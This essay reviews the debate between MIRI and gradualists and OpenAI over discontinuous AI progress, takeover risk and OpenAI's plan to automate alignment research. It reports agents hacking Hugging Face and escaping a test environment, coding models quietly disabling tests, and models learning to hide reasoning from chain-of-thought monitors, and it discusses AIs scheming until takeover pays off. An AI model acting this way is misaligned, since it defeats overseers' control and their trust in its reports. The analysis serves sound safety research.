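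Collier conceded that she had been careless in treating an intelligence explosion as essential to the book's argument, but she still thinks the argument needs a radical discontinuity. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and then sets out to escape. When a commenter objected that Sable differs from existing models only in degree, she asked why lessons from existing models wouldn't then help contain it. She also denies that there is a single level of intelligence at which a system can take over the world. Biological engineering, for example, may need many slow experiments that more thinking can't replace. There could be a wide range of intelligence levels at which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and the outcome would depend partly on how people respond.

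Harms is right that a single chance doesn't require a jump, but Collier is also right that it doesn't make failure certain. Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt when the last test closely resembles the real thing, and smooth progress makes a close resemblance more likely. To show that having only one try makes failure almost certain, MIRI needs to explain why the last safe system would be a poor guide to the first dangerous one, even if the two have almost the same abilities.

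One possible reason, from Harms, is that an AI that clearly can't take over has no use for plans to do so, and might start scheming only when such plans become worthwhile. Its conduct could then change sharply after a small gain in ability, a threshold effect that would not appear on any curve of capabilities. However, AIs may differ in how well they judge their chances, and some may try too early and fail visibly. It is uncertain whether this would happen often enough, and whether developers would respond, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that alignment will inevitably fail.

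### What the data show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon on METR's mainly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend held, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in under two years, which would be an enormous change without a jump.

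AI progress is uneven across kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This is some evidence against the idea that all abilities will arrive together.

The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up earlier, in April 2024. The best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after that date as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times steeper.

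OpenAI's data on pretraining show the sharpest change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, using text from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that a logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss improves more in nine months of the new trend than it did in the previous four years.

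The cause could be fairly mundane. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and suggests that it then applied the accumulated research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indexes don't show the break in trend that OpenAI's loss does. METR tentatively suggests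 that this is because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs.

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who responded to the OpenAI graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. That fits the idea of hidden thresholds. A lab could watch its loss fall smoothly and still not know what the next model would be able to do.

There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic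 redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, which would mean that each company sped up once rather than that the whole field sped up twice. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks the data fit a jump with the Mythos model followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

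| Measure | Acceleration? | Discontinuity? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Yes, from late 2024 | None visible |
| Epoch AI's benchmark measures | Yes, on three of four | A one-off jump with reasoning models |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Yes, from early 2026 | A sharp bend, but 13 models are too few to rule out a step |
| Anthropic's models | Yes, about twofold | Disputed |

Most of these measures fit a fast but continuous rise. None shows a jump comparable to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and developers could still study and retrain their systems after the jump that came with reasoning models. This evidence favours Christiano's 2022 forecast over Yudkowsky's, but such a fast rise may leave researchers little time to use what they learn.

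### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR independently investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In a separate report, shared by dprkay, OpenAI described a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, in which agents used other agents' work to gain access without permission.

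This is close to what gradualists would predict. The agents caused a serious failure before they were capable enough to make it irreversible, and outside investigators could then study their behavior. The agents also didn't wait until they were sure to win. This supports Christiano's expectation that dangerous tendencies would show up in weaker systems.

MIRI can accept all of this and still doubt that the lessons will apply to more capable AI. Harms argues that a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails may teach developers something, but gives them no experience with an AI that could succeed. Breaking into one platform also falls far short of taking over the world, and a system that understood its situation better might avoid an attack that investigators could trace.

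How well a lesson carries over to more capable models probably depends on what it is about. If OpenAI learns to close one channel between agents, a more capable group may find another. But if it learns that a certain kind of training produces agents that chase their scores by any means, that lesson should stay useful for as long as developers use that kind of training. Developers could check this by changing the training and seeing whether any improvement persists in the next, more capable model. Repeated successes would support the gradualists, although the last step to a system that could take over would remain untested.

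### Whether any evidence could count against MIRI

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a response to the book. Their main charge is that evidence can't refute the book's case, because if today's models behave well, a defender can always answer that the models are too weak for their behaviour to matter.

Collier makes a similar complaint when she calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The book uses Sydney, the 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that professed love for a journalist, as an example of AI going wrong. She objects that the book doesn't mention how rare hostility like Sydney's has since become. Harms replies that nobody has solved alignment even for current models, and mentions chatbots that feed users' delusions and coding models that quietly disable tests.

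Soares had anticipated the charge in 2022, when he listed what would and wouldn't change his mind. He also predicted that systems would improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. A full superintelligence without such a turn would certainly convince him, but he notes that this evidence would come too late to be useful.

It was fair of Soares to say in advance that he considers some evidence weak, and better than explaining it away afterwards, but he never defined the capability thresholds that could change his mind. AI systems now prove long-standing mathematical conjectures and complete software tasks that take people more than a day, and it is unclear from his list whether either meets one of those thresholds.

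Parts of MIRI's view are easier to test. Collier recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, and points out that it has spent years there. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. If so, the failed prediction damages his record as a forecaster more than it damages the central claim, which concerns a system nobody has built yet. The gradualist view is also hard to refute, because every failure that people survive is consistent with it.

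## MIRI's criticism of OpenAI's plan and similar plans

If useful AI systems arrive some time before dangerous ones, people could use them to work on alignment. OpenAI adopted this plan in August 2022, two months after Yudkowsky published his list. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one would probably be very difficult. They proposed instead to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people.

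### OpenAI's plan of 2022

OpenAI was already training its models on human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This had worked well on the models of the time. People preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to those of a model 100 times larger that wasn't. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. But Leike and his co-authors didn't expect human feedback to be enough for AGI, because people would no longer be able to judge the hardest work.

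They therefore wanted to train other models to help people judge. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The comments also helped people find flaws in summaries that humans had deliberately made wrong but plausible.

Eventually, AI systems would do almost all of the research and people would mostly review it. Leike and his co-authors expected these systems to be easier to align than a general superintelligence, because they would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. They added that language models had already absorbed a lot about human values from the internet, and that "out of the box" these models weren't independent agents with goals of their own. That last reason is weaker now that OpenAI builds agents that operate computers and carry out research projects.

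One of the limitations listed at the end of the post is close to MIRI's main objection. A model capable enough to contribute to alignment research might already be dangerous without proper alignment, in which case OpenAI couldn't count on much help from it. Leike had also conceded in March 2022, in a passage that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes, that most of the daily work in alignment research resembles ordinary AI research, so a system that can do alignment research might speed up ordinary AI research even more. OpenAI and MIRI thus agreed early on about how the plan could fail, but disagreed about how likely this was and whether to go ahead without knowing.

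### The 2022 challenge and the comments to Altman

MIRI replied in late 2022 with *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, in which Rob Bensinger wrote up a point that Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast. Yudkowsky and Soares strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish a plan, because writing one forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, while Soares guessed that individual staff had plans, or pieces of plans, that their company hadn't agreed on.

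They rejected the plan itself, which Bensinger described as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but they didn't explain why. They were thinking about writing a critique, and asked readers to write their own first, hoping to make theirs unnecessary.

One reader who took up the challenge pointed out that while alignment researchers use one model to study alignment, their colleagues are already building the next. The plan therefore works only if the company can delay the next model until the research is ready, or if the current model is safe without that research. When another reader asked what MIRI's own plan was, a MIRI staff member answered that it didn't have one, and that it had given up on its main research directions in late 2020 because they were progressing too slowly. MIRI's criticism could still be right, but OpenAI could fairly reply that MIRI had no alternative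 to offer.

Soares gave a reason for the rejection in early 2023, when he commented on a draft post about OpenAI's plans for AGI that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had shared. He wrote that the alignment plan Altman mentioned basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned. Altman cut his sentence about the plan from the published version.

Soares objects that the plan is circular. People who hand alignment research to an AI need to know that it is really trying to help, but they are relying on that research to learn how to make such an AI. An assistant with slightly wrong goals could produce work that looks good to reviewers but contains a flaw they can't see.

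Altman had also written that OpenAI would learn from deploying weaker systems to avoid a "one shot to get it right" scenario. Soares replied that deploying weak systems doesn't remove the one-shot problems he expects, which concern the *first critical try*. In the published post, Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize". Soares thought Altman had made room for more views without changing his own mind. Soares also thought capabilities were so far ahead that, if they stopped advancing, researchers would have many years of alignment work to catch up on. Altman added a sentence to that part of the post, saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase.

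### The test Soares puts to research plans

Soares's comments to Altman were brief, but he had explained in a 2022 survey of alignment research how he judges such plans. For each proposal, Soares asks whether it would help some desirable property survive the sharp left turn. He wrote most of the survey as imagined conversations, like the one with Vivek Hebbar, so the researchers' real views may differ.

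One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are planning to deceive anyone. Soares asks why truthfulness would survive the sharp left turn any better than other aims. He says nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue even a very simple aim, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, whereas truthfulness involves the operators' state of mind and difficult questions about what counts as manipulation.

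In another proposal, *eliciting latent knowledge*, developers would train a second system to read out what the main AI knows without relying on its honesty, including whether it is considering deception. A third system would use this information to expose bad behaviour, and gradient descent would then remove it.

Soares expects this to fail for several reasons:

- After the turn, many of the AI's new abilities may not have come from gradient descent, so developers may be unable to train away the misalignment that comes with them, at least quickly.
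- The AI's concepts may change too fast for the second system to follow. Soares imagines someone scanning mammals' brains throughout evolution, who has decoded the visual cortex well and then has to interpret a human thinking about topology.
- If the second system did keep up, it would itself have to be very capable. Developers would then have to keep *it* honest through a sharp left turn, which is the problem they started with.

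He is less critical of John Wentworth's work on *natural abstractions*. Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format that depends on the world rather than on the mind studying it. If so, even a very alien AI would have some concepts that people could recognize. Researchers who understood the format could find those concepts inside the AI and perhaps select the ones they want it to pursue.

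Soares doubts that this hypothesis is true in the way Wentworth needs. But if it were true and the research succeeded, people could identify an AI's concepts even after its understanding of the world had changed, which he thinks would solve a large part of the problem. He says that if two hundred people were working on a hundred fairly independent ideas of this kind, he would start to think the odds were in humanity's favour. He therefore judges a proposal by what it would achieve if it worked, and it can pass his test even if he expects it to fail.

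The usefulness of Soares's test depends on whether capabilities will jump as he predicts. If they instead grow over months or years, mostly through training that developers control, developers could keep retraining the system that reads out the AI's knowledge, and Soares's first two objections would be much weaker. Researchers who expect gradual progress therefore have good reason to work on things that fail his test.

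Soares wrote the survey shortly before OpenAI published its plan, but his reply to Eric Drexler also applies to it. Drexler wants to divide work among many narrow AI services, none of which pursues its own goals in the world. Soares answers that either the services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, and don't matter, or one of them has enough of it to raise the whole alignment problem. Similarly, an automated alignment researcher might be too weak to help or too strong to trust, and OpenAI's plan works only if there is a range of capability in between.

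### Leike's case for optimism

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, which Leike led with the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, and that OpenAI had committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a vast scale.

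Leike argued that people today need to align only the next generation of models, which can then help align its successor. He thought this was much easier than aligning a superintelligence because the next generation will be close to the present one. He didn't claim to know how to align a superintelligence, and allowed that people living today might never be able to.

He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. People often recognize a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves. If this is true of alignment research, a few human reviewers could direct many AI researchers.

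The generational argument depends on how errors build up. Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of being aligned well enough to help with the next, and ten generations separate today's models from superintelligence. If the chances are independent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten will be aligned well enough. The odds would improve if each generation were better at alignment research than the last, and worsen if a hidden flaw passed from one to the next. Small steps help most if people can still detect a failure after each one and go back.

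Reviewers can often evaluate research by checking a proof or rerunning an experiment, but it is much harder for them to check whether a training method will keep working on a system far more capable than any they have tested. Leike can answer that his plan only requires them to judge whether a method will work on the next generation of systems. But then his argument about evaluation also depends on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last.

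In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but did not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. The team didn't last until 2027. Leike criticized OpenAI when he left in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by publicly restating their commitment to safety.

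Leike, who moved to Anthropic, still defends the idea. According to a summary on Scene Wiki, he now argues that if developers are very confident in their existing AIs, they can use an AI slightly below superintelligence to do thousands of researcher-years of alignment work in a few months. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

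Leike's condition is almost the same as the one Soares gave Altman in 2023. Both think the plan needs early systems that people can trust. Leike thinks developers are on course to build them, but Soares doesn't.

### Two unknown thresholds

In March 2025, after OpenAI published a new page on its approach to safety, Harlan Stewart of MIRI, speaking only for himself, wrote *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*. He distinguishes the level of capability at which an AI could solve alignment from the level at which it could cause a global catastrophe. OpenAI's plan is safe only if AI reaches the first level well before the second. Stewart points out that nobody knows where either level is, how far apart they are, or whether they meaningfully differ.

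OpenAI acknowledged on the page that its belief in using AI to align superintelligence was "not yet proven", and said it would gather evidence as it built more capable systems. Stewart considers this backwards because, in his view, a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction has to show that it won't before building it. He compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 advertisement in which tobacco companies questioned the statistics on lung cancer.

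The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI proposed to test its assumption, and experiments on weaker models provide some evidence. But those experiments can show only that a model is not yet dangerous, not how much further developers can safely go, so OpenAI could pass the second level without first noticing that it was close.

Stewart also criticizes OpenAI for treating "continuous" progress as a reason to rely on trial and error. OpenAI expected that within a few years AI would begin changing the world by more than the world has changed since the 1500s. Stewart replies that being able to predict an upheaval on that scale doesn't make it any safer.

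### What OpenAI concedes in 2026

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, now accepts much of MIRI's diagnosis. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As AI systems become smarter, they work with more abstract concepts in situations less like their training, and the values they learned may not carry over.

He describes weaknesses in both of the main training methods. One is to reward a model for following a written set of principles, which works only if training covers enough situations. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating humans but broke the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The other method is to build on the good behaviour that a model picks up from text in pretraining. If developers then train the model hard enough on difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning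 to fit them.

Pachocki also reports that OpenAI's main way of checking for such failures is getting weaker. Its researchers read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. They try not to train the model on how this text looks, so that it has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by monitoring the network's internals. Until someone does, this is a serious problem for automated alignment research, which requires people to oversee the AI researchers.

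Pachocki still wants to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it. He thinks people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalization soon without help from more powerful AI. MIRI treats the lack of such a theory as a reason not to build more powerful AI. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing quickly is that people will need aligned AI to defend themselves against other AIs. He also reports that the model GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of intelligence.

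Mowshowitz (2026), in his own *An Alien Mind*, praises the essay's warnings but objects that an automated alignment researcher looks very similar to an AI that can improve itself, and that OpenAI isn't trying to avoid building such an AI. Leike raised the same problem in 2022. Pachocki confirms that OpenAI is steering its research towards self-improvement, because he thinks a company can't stay at the frontier otherwise. He would prefer the whole field to combine stronger safety work with coordinated slowdowns.

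In November, OpenAI's chief scientist called for industry-wide limits on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Brockman took this up a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their two principles, as quoted by Downes (2026, *People must remain in control of the future*), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

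One of their reasons differs from MIRI's. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky would trust a true "Sovereign", but doesn't expect anyone to build one on the first try.

| MIRI's position | OpenAI's position in late 2026 |
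|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training may not carry over to a more capable system | Accepts this as the fundamental challenge |
| Nobody understands how training shapes an AI well enough to predict what it will do | Largely accepts this, and relies on experiments and monitoring |
| AI companies should not race ahead | Partly accepts this, and wants shared limits and slowdowns |
| Developers can't rely on AI to solve alignment unless it is already very aligned | Still plans to work on alignment with an automated researcher |
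| Nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods | Rejects a halt, and calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI |

The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment.

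Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's perplexity data by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. This is also an objection to using perplexity to set limits, since a dangerous ability might appear before a model reaches the limit. Altman and Brockman avoid part of this problem by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But according to Pachocki, OpenAI's ability to monitor its models is already declining, so a strict version of the rule could soon require the company to stop.
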